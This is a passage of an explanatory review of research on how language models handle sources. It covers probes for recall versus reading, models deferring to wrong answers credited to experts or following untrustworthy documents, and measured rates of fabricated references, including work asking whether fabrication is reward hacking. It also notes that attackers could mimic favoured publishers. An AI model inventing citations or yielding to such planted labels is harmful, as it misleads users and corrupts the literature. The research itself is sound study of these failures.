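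The model also has no single place where such an entry could go. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, summarise earlier research as showing that no single weight encodes a fact. Recall depends on patterns of activity spread across the network.

A model can still learn the words "Ortmann showed in 2015", because it learns a name in the text in the same way as the rest of the sentence. It may produce the citation even if it learned most of what it can state about night shifts from the forum. A correct citation is therefore not evidence that the model learned the claim from the cited paper. Developers can train models to link what they learn to source identifiers, but ordinary pretraining does not do this.

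Retrieval puts a source in the model's input, but the model may still answer from its weights without using it, and the wording may be identical either way.

### Telling recall from reading

As a model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. Researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to detect some property from these numbers, in this case whether the model's answer came from its input or its weights.

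To train a probe, researchers need examples in which they know where the answer came from. Brink and colleagues made theirs from Wikipedia passages. They first asked a model about a named person, place or thing without showing it the passage. If the model could supply the name, they deleted it from the passage, so the model had to recall it to complete a closing sentence. If it could not, they left the name in, so the model had to get it from the passage. They collected at least 24,000 examples for each of three models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, which have seven or eight billion weights each.

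A simple linear probe that combined all the layers scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on F1, a measure in which 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Wording gives some help, since well-known names tend to appear in different passages from obscure ones, but it cannot explain the whole result, because classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68. The probe also reached an accuracy of at least 0.92 on two sets of questions it had not trained on.

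When the researchers put the correct answer into an unrelated passage as a decoy, the linear probe's score fell to 0.72. A more complex probe fell to 0.54, close to chance, apparently because it had learned to detect repeated words. The linear probe did better when the model could recall a fact and the passage was simply irrelevant, classifying 92 per cent of those answers as coming from the weights.

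The probe can help explain the model's mistakes. Errors increased by up to about 70 per cent when the model needed to recall a fact but drew on a misleading passage, and by about 30 per cent when it needed the passage but relied on its weights. Using the right source didn't guarantee a correct answer. Every model needs its own probe, and the method works poorly on text that has no clear name to examine.

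The most important case for retrieval is when the model could have used either source. Here the probe classified 87 per cent of answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models strongly favour the text they are given, but this figure can't be checked as the others can, because nobody has an independent record of which source the model used.

The same overlap causes errors in another group of tools, which remove parts of the input and measure how much the answer changes. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that removing a passage has little effect if the model can recall the same information from its weights. The passage then gets a low score, as an irrelevant one would, even though it supports the answer. They tested four such tools by comparing a model before and after further training on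 some of the relevant material. For Llama 3 8B, the tools' rankings of the passages agreed only weakly between the two versions, with scores from 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. They also adapted the tools to sort passages by whether their content was already in the weights, but the results were unreliable.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) study the overlap itself in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They call their method Computational Reality Monitoring, after the psychological term for telling perceived events from imagined ones. They run a model once with a document in its input and once without, then subtract one hidden state from the other at the last token. At each selected layer, they reduce the difference to a number for how far the state moved in a chosen direction. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

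Researchers used nine models and passages from Wikipedia to test a method for detecting whether a model saw a passage in training. They treated passages from before March 2017 as seen and those from after January 2018 as unseen. The method scored between 0.71 and 0.95, where the score is the chance that it ranks a seen passage above an unseen one and 0.5 is guessing. Standard methods that use only the probability the model assigns to the text scored between 0.55 and 0.60. When the researchers matched passages by topic for three of the models, the scores changed by less than 0.06.

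The method did no better than chance on another benchmark, MIMIR. Yu and colleagues blame differences in where MIMIR's seen and unseen documents came from, but this isn't fully convincing, since such differences would normally make the two groups easier to tell apart. The Wikipedia passages also differ in age, and matching by topic may not remove every sign of the age difference, so part of the method's success could come from recognising newer material.

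Yu and colleagues state that the method cannot certify which source any individual answer used, even if it detects training exposure perfectly. A model can read a document in its input even though it saw the same document in training, and it can recall similar text when the document is new to it. Exposure makes recall possible, and the method detects an average difference between the two groups of documents. The researchers also state that finding no difference would not prove a model safe, because the model might rely on its weights in a way that leaves no detectable trace.

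Someone checking references cannot use either method to find which of the millions of training documents a recalled claim came from. At best, a probe can indicate that the model did not take its answer from the page it cites.

### The same claim under different names

When the input labels a claim with a source, a model doesn't need to infer the source. Researchers can then change only the label and see whether the model's answer changes.

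For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of articles with the same content but different publishers, and asked which was better. Several models consistently favoured particular publishers, and instructions to ignore the source had little effect. Some preferences were sensible, such as choosing papers labelled as coming from *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the subject was medicine, but 19 per cent when it was computer vision. Others depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons when it was identified by its full name, but only 53 per cent when it was identified by its social media handle. Khan and colleagues warn that people could exploit such preferences by imitating the name of a favoured source.

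Attributing a wrong answer to an expert can also make a model abandon a correct one. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, put 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B. They asked each question plainly, then repeated it with a sentence saying who had chosen a particular wrong option. When the models had first answered correctly, they switched to that option 41.1 per cent of the time if it was credited to "a subject expert", compared with 12.5 per cent if it was credited to "most people". The effect of the expert label ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 66 per cent for Gemma.

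Ravikiran and Vohra note that deferring to an expert isn't necessarily a mistake, because the models couldn't have known that the researchers had made up the claim. A better test of judgement is whether a model adjusts to the source's reliability. In another part of the study, the sentence credited the wrong option to a source that is correct 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer for the wrong option.

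| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude responded to the stated reliability, at least at the top of the range. GPT-5.4 rarely switched and Qwen switched about a quarter of the time, whatever the stated reliability. The smallest percentages may be noise, since the researchers did not report how often models switch to that option without prompting. They also turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the models had to answer at once.

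Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, worked out how large the adjustment should be. Suppose a source picks the correct one of four options with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If option X is correct, the source names X with probability r. If another option is correct, it names X with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the source's choice should multiply the odds that X is correct by the ratio of the two, 3r/(1 − r). In logarithms, the shift is

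Δ = log(3r/(1 − r))

A source that is right 25 per cent of the time does no better than chance, so the shift is zero. Below 25 per cent, the shift is negative, because the source's choice is then evidence against X.

The researchers tested two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, up to 500 times per question to measure how the probability of each answer changed. Both moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt described the source as never right. As the stated accuracy rose from 5 to 95 per cent, the shift should have grown by 5.89, but it grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

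The experiment behind the paper's title credited the suggestion to a professor, a friend or a dog. The professor had the most influence, while the friend and the dog had almost the same effect. In both models, the dog's opinion produced an average shift of at least 2, enough to raise an answer's probability from 25 to 71 per cent. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" produced a shift of about 0.44, enough to raise 25 per cent to 34. The models responded to a plain denial, moving strongly away from X when a professor said that the answer was *not* X. But they had difficulty using a description of the source to discount a suggestion by the right amount.

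Guo and colleagues also placed the suggestions inside a mock retrieved document and added a warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the shift by about 1 to 2 but did not remove it. The models tested are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results may not carry over to those.

Larger models have had similar trouble with unreliable documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models a question together with one document that answered it and 15 irrelevant ones. The document with the answer was written in the style of an untrustworthy source, such as fan fiction or an anonymous manifesto, and labelled as such. The models had instructions to ignore sources that were not clearly trustworthy and to say "I don't know" if necessary. Every model repeated the untrustworthy information more than 35 per cent of the time, and most did so nearly always. Yet all of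 them could identify the better sources when asked directly.

The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. It seems easier for a model to copy a good alternative than to give no answer. The test included GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the percentages are out of date. The test is still useful for separating the ability to rank sources from the ability to act on the ranking.

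### How far the comparison holds

People and models both fill in a plausible source when they have no record of the real one. A nurse may credit a finding to a famous researcher, and a model without a search tool writes the author, journal and year that best fit the sentence. Either attribution can look like a memory of a particular publication, even though it is a guess.

People and models lose track of sources for different reasons, however. People often have information about a source at first and lose it with time or distraction. In ordinary pretraining, a model never receives the source as a separate piece of information, and its weights don't decay between conversations. The experiments with labels in prompts don't involve forgetting, since the word "dog" is still in the input when the model answers. They are therefore not a machine version of the sleeper effect, in which people correctly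 discount a poor source at first but later stop doing so.

The framework nevertheless suggests that if memories of perceived and imagined events differ in their features, answers that a model reads and answers that it recalls might also differ internally. Brink and colleagues' results support this for short factual answers. But a model may not use a difference that researchers can detect with a probe, and neither probing study shows that a model uses this one when naming a source.

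The framework also predicts more confusion between sources that resemble each other. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models generally made more errors with pairs of real news articles than with invented documents in very different styles, such as an encyclopedia entry and a fan-fiction story. They suggest the reliable news article was harder to pick out because both had a similar style. The two sets of documents differed in other ways too, so the result supports the prediction only indirectly.

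Jacoby and colleagues' results with distracted students suggest that checking a source takes effort, so models should do better if they can reason before answering. In *The SMeL Test*, reasoning models did considerably better than the others, and Ahdritz and Kleiman think this is because these models can write down a judgement of each source and then use it. But Guo and colleagues' models also reasoned before answering, and one of them wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." A model can use extra reasoning to check a source or to justify following a bad one.

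In a model, the closest counterpart to the sleeper effect would be learning a false claim and a warning about it from the same document, then later stating the claim without the warning. Researchers can't test this by putting both in a prompt, because the model can still read the warning when it answers. They have to train the model on the claim and the warning together, then ask about the claim alone.

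## Why models invent sources, and how often they do when asked

Without a search tool, a language model has to write a reference from its weights alone. The format of a reference appeared millions of times in its training data, but the details of a particular paper may have appeared only a few times or not at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each gave a different title, all plausible for a computer scientist, but none gave the right title or year.

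### The parts of an invented reference

An invented reference often contains pieces of real ones. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One of the papers it listed did not exist, but most parts of the reference resembled something real.

| Part | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Closest real counterpart |
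|---|---|---|
| Authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra, J. Sikora | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, co-authors of a 2007 marketing paper |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis", a 2005 paper by other authors |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | The journal exists |
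| Year, volume and pages | 2010, volume 12, pages 1–10 | No such article, though volume 9 appeared in 2008 |

Even when a model names a real paper, it often gets the co-authors wrong. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, examined 7,581 model-written references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was right in 97.1 per cent and the year in 95.8 per cent, but only 51.7 per cent of the author lists they could check were correct. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had invented the rest.

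In a longer version of the GPT-4.1 study, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), Niimi suggests this happens because models have fewer chances to learn co-authors, journal names and page numbers, which rarely appear outside reference lists, than titles and first authors, which appear in all sorts of text.

Niimi also concludes that models hardly learn publication years, but the prompt may have caused this result. Niimi asked for "recent" papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. The paper prints four errors beside the correct records, and in all four GPT-4.1 had dated an older paper 2023. Topaz and colleagues' much higher figure for publication years also suggests that the problem is not general.

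Errors of this kind have appeared in print. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example of a citation in the computing education literature whose title and conference are real but whose listed authors are all wrong. Its page range starts at 974, but no paper in those proceedings begins on that page.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that a model can state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their argument concerns *arbitrary* facts, which cannot be worked out from rules the way a sum can. One example is who wrote a particular paper.

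Suppose a training collection mentions papers ten times. One paper is mentioned five times, another twice, and three others once each. The *singleton rate*, the share of mentions that belong to papers appearing exactly once, is 3/10. A method devised by the mathematician Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next mention will be of a paper missing from the collection, here about 30 per cent. If many papers appear only once, many similar papers were probably left out by chance.

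A model that predicts such text well should therefore give about 30 per cent of its probability to papers absent from its training data. But it cannot distinguish the real papers among these from plausible combinations of title and author that match nothing. The false combinations vastly outnumber the real papers, so almost all of that probability goes to papers that do not exist. If the model writes references by drawing from its probabilities, about three in ten will be false.

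Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They prove that, with at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above 1/m and how often those answers occur in the training text. It measures miscalibration in the model's probabilities, not in the confidence it expresses in words. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave these answers too much or too little probability overall could predict the text better by correcting the error.

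For example, suppose that users ask for the first page of a paper and that every paper could start on any of 1,000 pages, which leaves 999 wrong answers. The training data contain 100 million examples, and in 20 million of them the paper appears nowhere else. These numbers are invented. The bound is then

0.2 − 2/999 − (35 + 6 ln 100,000,000)/10,000 − δ ≈ 0.183 − δ

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a false page number at least 18.3 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper limit, which shows that some calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20.1 per cent in this case. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone would be about 0.9, and the bound would be uninformative.

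Kalai and colleagues' proof compares writing answers with judging whether they are true. To use a model as a judge, they accept the answers to which it gives a high enough probability. They show that the model's rate of false answers is at least twice its error rate as a judge, apart from small corrections. No judge can reliably recognise an arbitrary fact that it has never seen, so a model that tries to state such facts must make errors.

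The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors and that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, which can be written only one way. It also assumes that users ask about each paper as often as the training text mentions it. Real text contains mistakes, and users may ask about obscure papers more often than the text mentions them. Both would tend to raise the error rate. Patterns could lower it because a model can, for example, partly work out a volume number from the year.

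### Does the argument apply to references?

Kalai and Vempala doubt that their argument explains invented titles. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. If nearly every paper appears more than once, the singleton rate is low and the bound does not force a calibrated model to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as another cause, since a model's weights must also store many other kinds of information.

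This objection is weaker for other parts of a reference. A CV or an index gives the full list of authors, but a sentence that mentions the paper may name only the first. Developers also remove duplicate text before training, so any one record appears fewer times in the training data.

The bound also concerns *base models*, which have only been through pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a developer could avoid false answers with a program that looks up the answers to a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know", though it would be a badly calibrated predictor of text. They therefore reject the common claim that such errors are inevitable.

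*Innovation* (2026) shows mathematically that the original 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it. This probably matters less for references than for questions with few possible answers, because there are an enormous number of plausible false references.

Simulations support the general relationship. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites experiments in which changing the amount of novelty in the training data changed the rate of false statements as predicted. But *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the size of the effect varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so the bound shouldn't be treated as an exact formula. The singleton rate can help explain why models invent rare facts,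 but it can't predict how often a particular chatbot will invent a reference.

### How much repetition a model needs

The theory separates facts seen once from facts seen more often, but real models seem to need far more than two exposures to a fact. Outsiders can't count how often a paper appears in GPT-4.1's training text, so Niimi used the paper's citation count on Google Scholar as a stand-in. Niimi asked the model to recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 named papers that did not exist.

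Among the real papers, the model's references matched the true record more closely for papers with more citations, with a correlation of 0.75 between closeness of match and the logarithm of the citation count. On a fitted curve, the midpoint between poor and near-perfect recall was at about 90 citations. Near-perfect references began to cluster at around 1,000 citations, and the least-cited paper in that cluster had 1,248.

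These thresholds are rough, because they come from one model and about 80 papers that it chose itself. A high citation count does not guarantee a correct reference. GPT-4.1 credited the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", though the closest real paper had 19,612 citations. Goodfellow's group had published two famous papers with almost identical titles, and other researchers had written surveys of the subject. The model seems to have blended these works, an error Niimi calls *memory interference*.

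Models also do worse on obscure subjects, as the repetition account predicts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* summarises a 2025 experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6 per cent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 per cent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In an earlier study by Mugaanyi and colleagues, the fabrication rate exceeded 80 per cent for prompts that referred to lower-income countries. Subjects also differ in ways other than how often they appear in training text, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of repetition.

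### How later training encourages an answer

A model that lacks a reference may guess one instead of saying so, because common tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, guessing can only raise the score. Developers who train models to do well on such tests may therefore be training them to guess, so Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers.

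Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, measured how models' invention of sources changes between pretraining and the finished model. The main experiment tested three families of publicly available models, with 8 to 70 billion weights, at four stages of training each. The models answered 900 questions about well-known, obscure and nonexistent works in medicine, US law and other academic fields.

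For obscure works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated reference rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent in finished models. Most of the increase came in the first stage after pretraining, when models learn from example answers. In a later analysis that added three models, the rise was smaller, from 8.1 to 44.8 per cent.

Base models seldom cite anything, so this doesn't show that they are more careful about sources. One base model gave a reference in 5.3 per cent of its answers, compared with 76.3 per cent for the finished version. Later training may teach a model to supply references without teaching it many new sources.

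The wording of the request also had a large effect. With no extra instruction, finished models fabricated a reference in an estimated 34.2 per cent of answers. Asking for at least two academic citations raised this to 73.7 per cent. Asking for a longer answer, with no mention of sources, raised it to about 45 per cent, so length explains only part of the increase. Naboulsi counted answers with at least one false reference, so an answer with more references had more chances to be counted.

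One question in the paper is whether models invent references because training rewarded answers that look well supported. Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven", because the models may just be following the instruction to cite. Researchers would have to change the reward during training to separate the two explanations.

### Fabrication rates in ten models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by the civil engineer M. Z. Naser, reports one of the largest tests of models without search. Ten models produced 69,557 references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Software compared each reference with three databases and scored the match from 0 to 100, with up to 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year. The main analysis treated every reference that scored below 80 as fabricated, and a second analysis lowered the threshold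 to 65.

| Model | Fabricated if below 80 | Fabricated if below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

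The second column is probably closer to the share of phantom references. In a sample of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, an AI checker with web search judged 71 to be real. References in that range make up 58.3 per cent of those classed as fabricated under the stricter rule, so the headline range of 11.4 to 56.8 per cent includes many real papers with wrong details. Another 31 per cent looked like corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6 per cent did not detectably resemble any indexed publication.

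Under the stricter rule, the rates also varied by field, from 26.6 per cent in artificial intelligence to 50.1 per cent in structural engineering. Naser suggests this is because models see much more openly available text about artificial intelligence. References that several models produced independently were much more likely to be real, so checking for agreement between models could help filter out invented ones.

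The paper also gives a fabrication rate of 74.1 per cent for requests for "recent" papers and 55.0 per cent for "seminal" ones. These figures need caution because its table of models gives an overall rate of 41.7 per cent, which can't be the average of two higher figures. The table probably also includes prompts in which models chose papers from a supplied list. If so, it understates how often these models fabricate references from memory. All ten models did worse on recent papers than on seminal ones, so the direction of that difference is more reliable than its size.

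The paper also reports that none of the models produced a formal citation in 3,030 responses when nobody asked for one, and concludes that asking for citations causes the fabrication. But the instructions for these responses told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references, so the result shows that the models followed that instruction. In Naboulsi's experiment, models often cited sources without an added instruction to do so, although many of the questions invited a reference because they were about particular works.

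### Rates for newer and larger models

Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18 per cent. Figures from that year are now mainly of historical interest. Naser's test is more recent but did not include the largest models.

Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models, including several flagship models, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 per cent, and 31.8 per cent of their responses were correct in every bibliographic field.

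The test may be harder than ordinary use because a suitable real paper may not exist for every passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a fabrication that had appeared in print.

Models that found real papers equally often differed widely in how well they described them.

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct in those references | All responses correct in every field |
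|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2 per cent, largely because it declined to give a reference in 52.1 per cent of responses. When it did answer, it fabricated the reference 21.3 per cent of the time. At the other extreme, the small model Ministral 3B had a fabrication rate of 98.4 per cent and never produced a real paper with a working identifier.

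The researchers also used the 50 published fabrications to check whether models inherit false references from the literature. Given the same passages, the models rarely repeated these fabrications. The titles they produced had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published ones, where 1 means identical, and only 0.1 per cent of the identifiers matched. When these models fabricated a reference, they therefore seem to have invented a new one. This is weak evidence against inheritance in general, because models had little chance of learning a fabrication that appeared in only a few papers or after their training ended.

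*Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports a larger test, which gave six models 63,944 passages with missing citations. The share of their references that matched a database ranged from 39.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 81.9 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. For GPT-5.1 it was 70.5 per cent. In a sample of GPT-5.1's unmatched references, 79 per cent were invented or had inaccurate titles, which suggests that about 23 per cent of all its references had one of these faults.

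### When models can search

Early AI search tools often failed to identify the source of news excerpts, a task that should have suited them. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight of these tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly, and error rates ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the tools fabricated links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals.

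Later measurements of fabricated links are much lower. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that eight models with search had fabricated 4.8 per cent of the web addresses they cited. The rate was 10.7 per cent for two *deep research agents*, which run many searches and combine the results into a long report. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, fabricated 13.3 per cent and OpenAI's 3.5 per cent. In all, 10.1 per cent of OpenAI's links failed to open, but most of these had worked in the past.

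The researchers suspect that agents sometimes blend the patterns of several real addresses into a new one. If so, a system could avoid the problem by citing only pages it has visited, and some chatbots now come close to this. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 93.8 per cent of the links ChatGPT cited with GPT-4.1 had appeared in its search results, compared with 98.5 per cent with GPT-5 and 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.2. These figures do not measure miscitation, because a link from the search results can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

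A search tool helps a model only if the model uses it. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on legal questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Without a search tool, only five of the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could recall any Thai law. With one, 27 of the 33 models scored higher and the other six scored lower. In a related experiment, the researchers gave models an index containing the correct versions of the laws, and only the models that searched it gave better answers.

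A model can find the right paper and still get the reference wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search on 931 papers, including little-cited ones and ones published after the models' training data ended. All three models made widespread errors in individual fields of the references. Topaz and colleagues recommend that search tools supply the complete record, so that the model does not have to fill in the authors itself.

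## Counts of invented references in published work

Researchers search published papers for references that match no known work to count how many invented references reach print. Tests of models can't provide this count, because authors, reviewers and editors may remove some invented references before publication. Indexes miss many real works, such as old books and obscure conference papers, so the results depend heavily on how each team distinguishes unlisted works from nonexistent ones.

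### An excess of unmatched titles

Zhao and colleagues extracted 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers in the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles. They used a random tenth of PubMed Central's papers from 2020 to 2025.

Software looked up each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic works, and matched 95.1 per cent. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to set aside entries that were probably not academic references, which left 2.33 per cent unmatched. Correcting titles that the software had extracted badly reduced this to 1.54 per cent, and a Google Scholar search found some of the rest.

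Some real works still had no match. The unmatched share was fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so Zhao and colleagues treat that level as the normal failure rate of their method. They attribute only the later excess to invention:

invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the unmatched share was 1.0 per cent before 2023 and 1.3 per cent in 2025. A million references from 2025 would then include 13,000 unmatched ones, and about 3,000 of these would count as invented. The calculation cannot identify which 3,000. The actual analysis uses a regression to estimate how the excess changed over time, with these results for August 2025:

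| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated share invented | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues seem to have scaled up their PubMed Central figure to cover the whole collection, because a tenth of its papers would contain far fewer than 8,140 invented references at that rate. If so, almost two-thirds of the August total came from journal articles rather than preprints.

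The figure of 146,932 for 2025 is partly a projection. The observed trends run to August, and the researchers assumed they continued until December.

The estimate also assumes that the normal failure rate has not changed since 2022. If authors now cite more material that indexes cover poorly, or if the newest works are not yet indexed, the excess will include some real publications. The Google Scholar search should reduce this problem. Zhao and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too low, because they tolerate spelling and formatting errors and look only for nonexistent titles.

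The excess is spread thinly over many papers, so a few authors with wholly invented bibliographies can't account for most of it. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1. The increases were larger on SSRN, at 7.4 and 2.0 points.

### Who cites phantoms, and who gets the credit

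To compare authors, Zhao and colleagues gave each unmatched reference a probability of being invented, based on its date. They compared papers containing such references with others from the same period and field. Last-named authors on papers with probably invented references had published 27 per cent less before 2023 in PubMed Central, and 62 to 73 per cent less in the preprint collections. Papers with fewer authors also had higher rates of probably invented references.

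Names in the invented references on arXiv were 22.2 per cent less likely to match an existing researcher than names in real references. The researchers they did match had, on average, 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than those credited in comparable real references. One would expect this if models favour names that were common in their training text. The invented references also credited authors with male names 6.4 percentage points more often.

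The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that AI recommendations are redirecting more credit than the invented references alone show. But authors who rely on a chatbot may know less of the literature, and might have chosen famous names anyway.

### What passes moderation and review

Volunteer moderators and automated tools screen submissions to arXiv, but they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and estimated that the share of invented references in them had reached 2.2 per cent by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Manuscripts with invented references evidently tend to have other faults that lead to rejection. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8 per cent of the invented references still appeared on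 the site.

Journals removed few of the invented references that reached them. For 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, the researchers checked the published versions in PubMed Central and report that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained. That figure is too high if the analysis counted real but unindexed works as invented, since journals would have no reason to remove them. It also leaves out preprints that journals rejected.

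Invented references were most common in the tenth of biomedical journals with the lowest impact and least common in the tenth with the highest. In the groups between them, the rate varied from 0.11 to 0.24 per cent with no clear trend.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the weak filter. Its survey, which Tay cites on copying BibTeX entries, included 30 respondents who answered as reviewers. Of these, 76.7 per cent said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80 per cent had never suspected a fake one in a submission.

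### Phantoms that count as real

Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if a Google Scholar search returned a clear match or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with the same title. This rule avoids counting real works as invented when they exist online only as citations, but it also accepts an invented work once enough papers have cited it.

The Van der Geer reference from Elsevier's template, which has more than 500 citations, would almost certainly count as valid. A supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips might too. Xu and colleagues found it only in Google Scholar's citation records, searched the named journal's archive by hand without finding it, and counted it as a phantom.

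The estimate of 146,932 may therefore leave out the invented references that have spread most widely. It is better at counting new ones that few other papers have repeated.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the share of references that match no real publication but that Google Scholar already lists because other papers cite them. This share gives some idea of what the rule may miss, and it has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. The rise makes manual checking less reliable, because an author who searches for one of these references may find an entry for it. It doesn't establish that people are copying the references from one another, since a preprint and its journal version could both cite the same one.

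### Checking references one by one

Maxim Topaz, the nursing and data science researcher who led the test of 26 models, asked a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references. The journal's editor still found one that did not exist, he recalls in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. He and his colleagues then looked for similar cases in published work.

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) report on 2,471,758 open-access papers added to PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 18, 2026. They checked only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, a number that should lead to the cited paper's record. The other 23 per cent of references were mostly to websites, books and reports.

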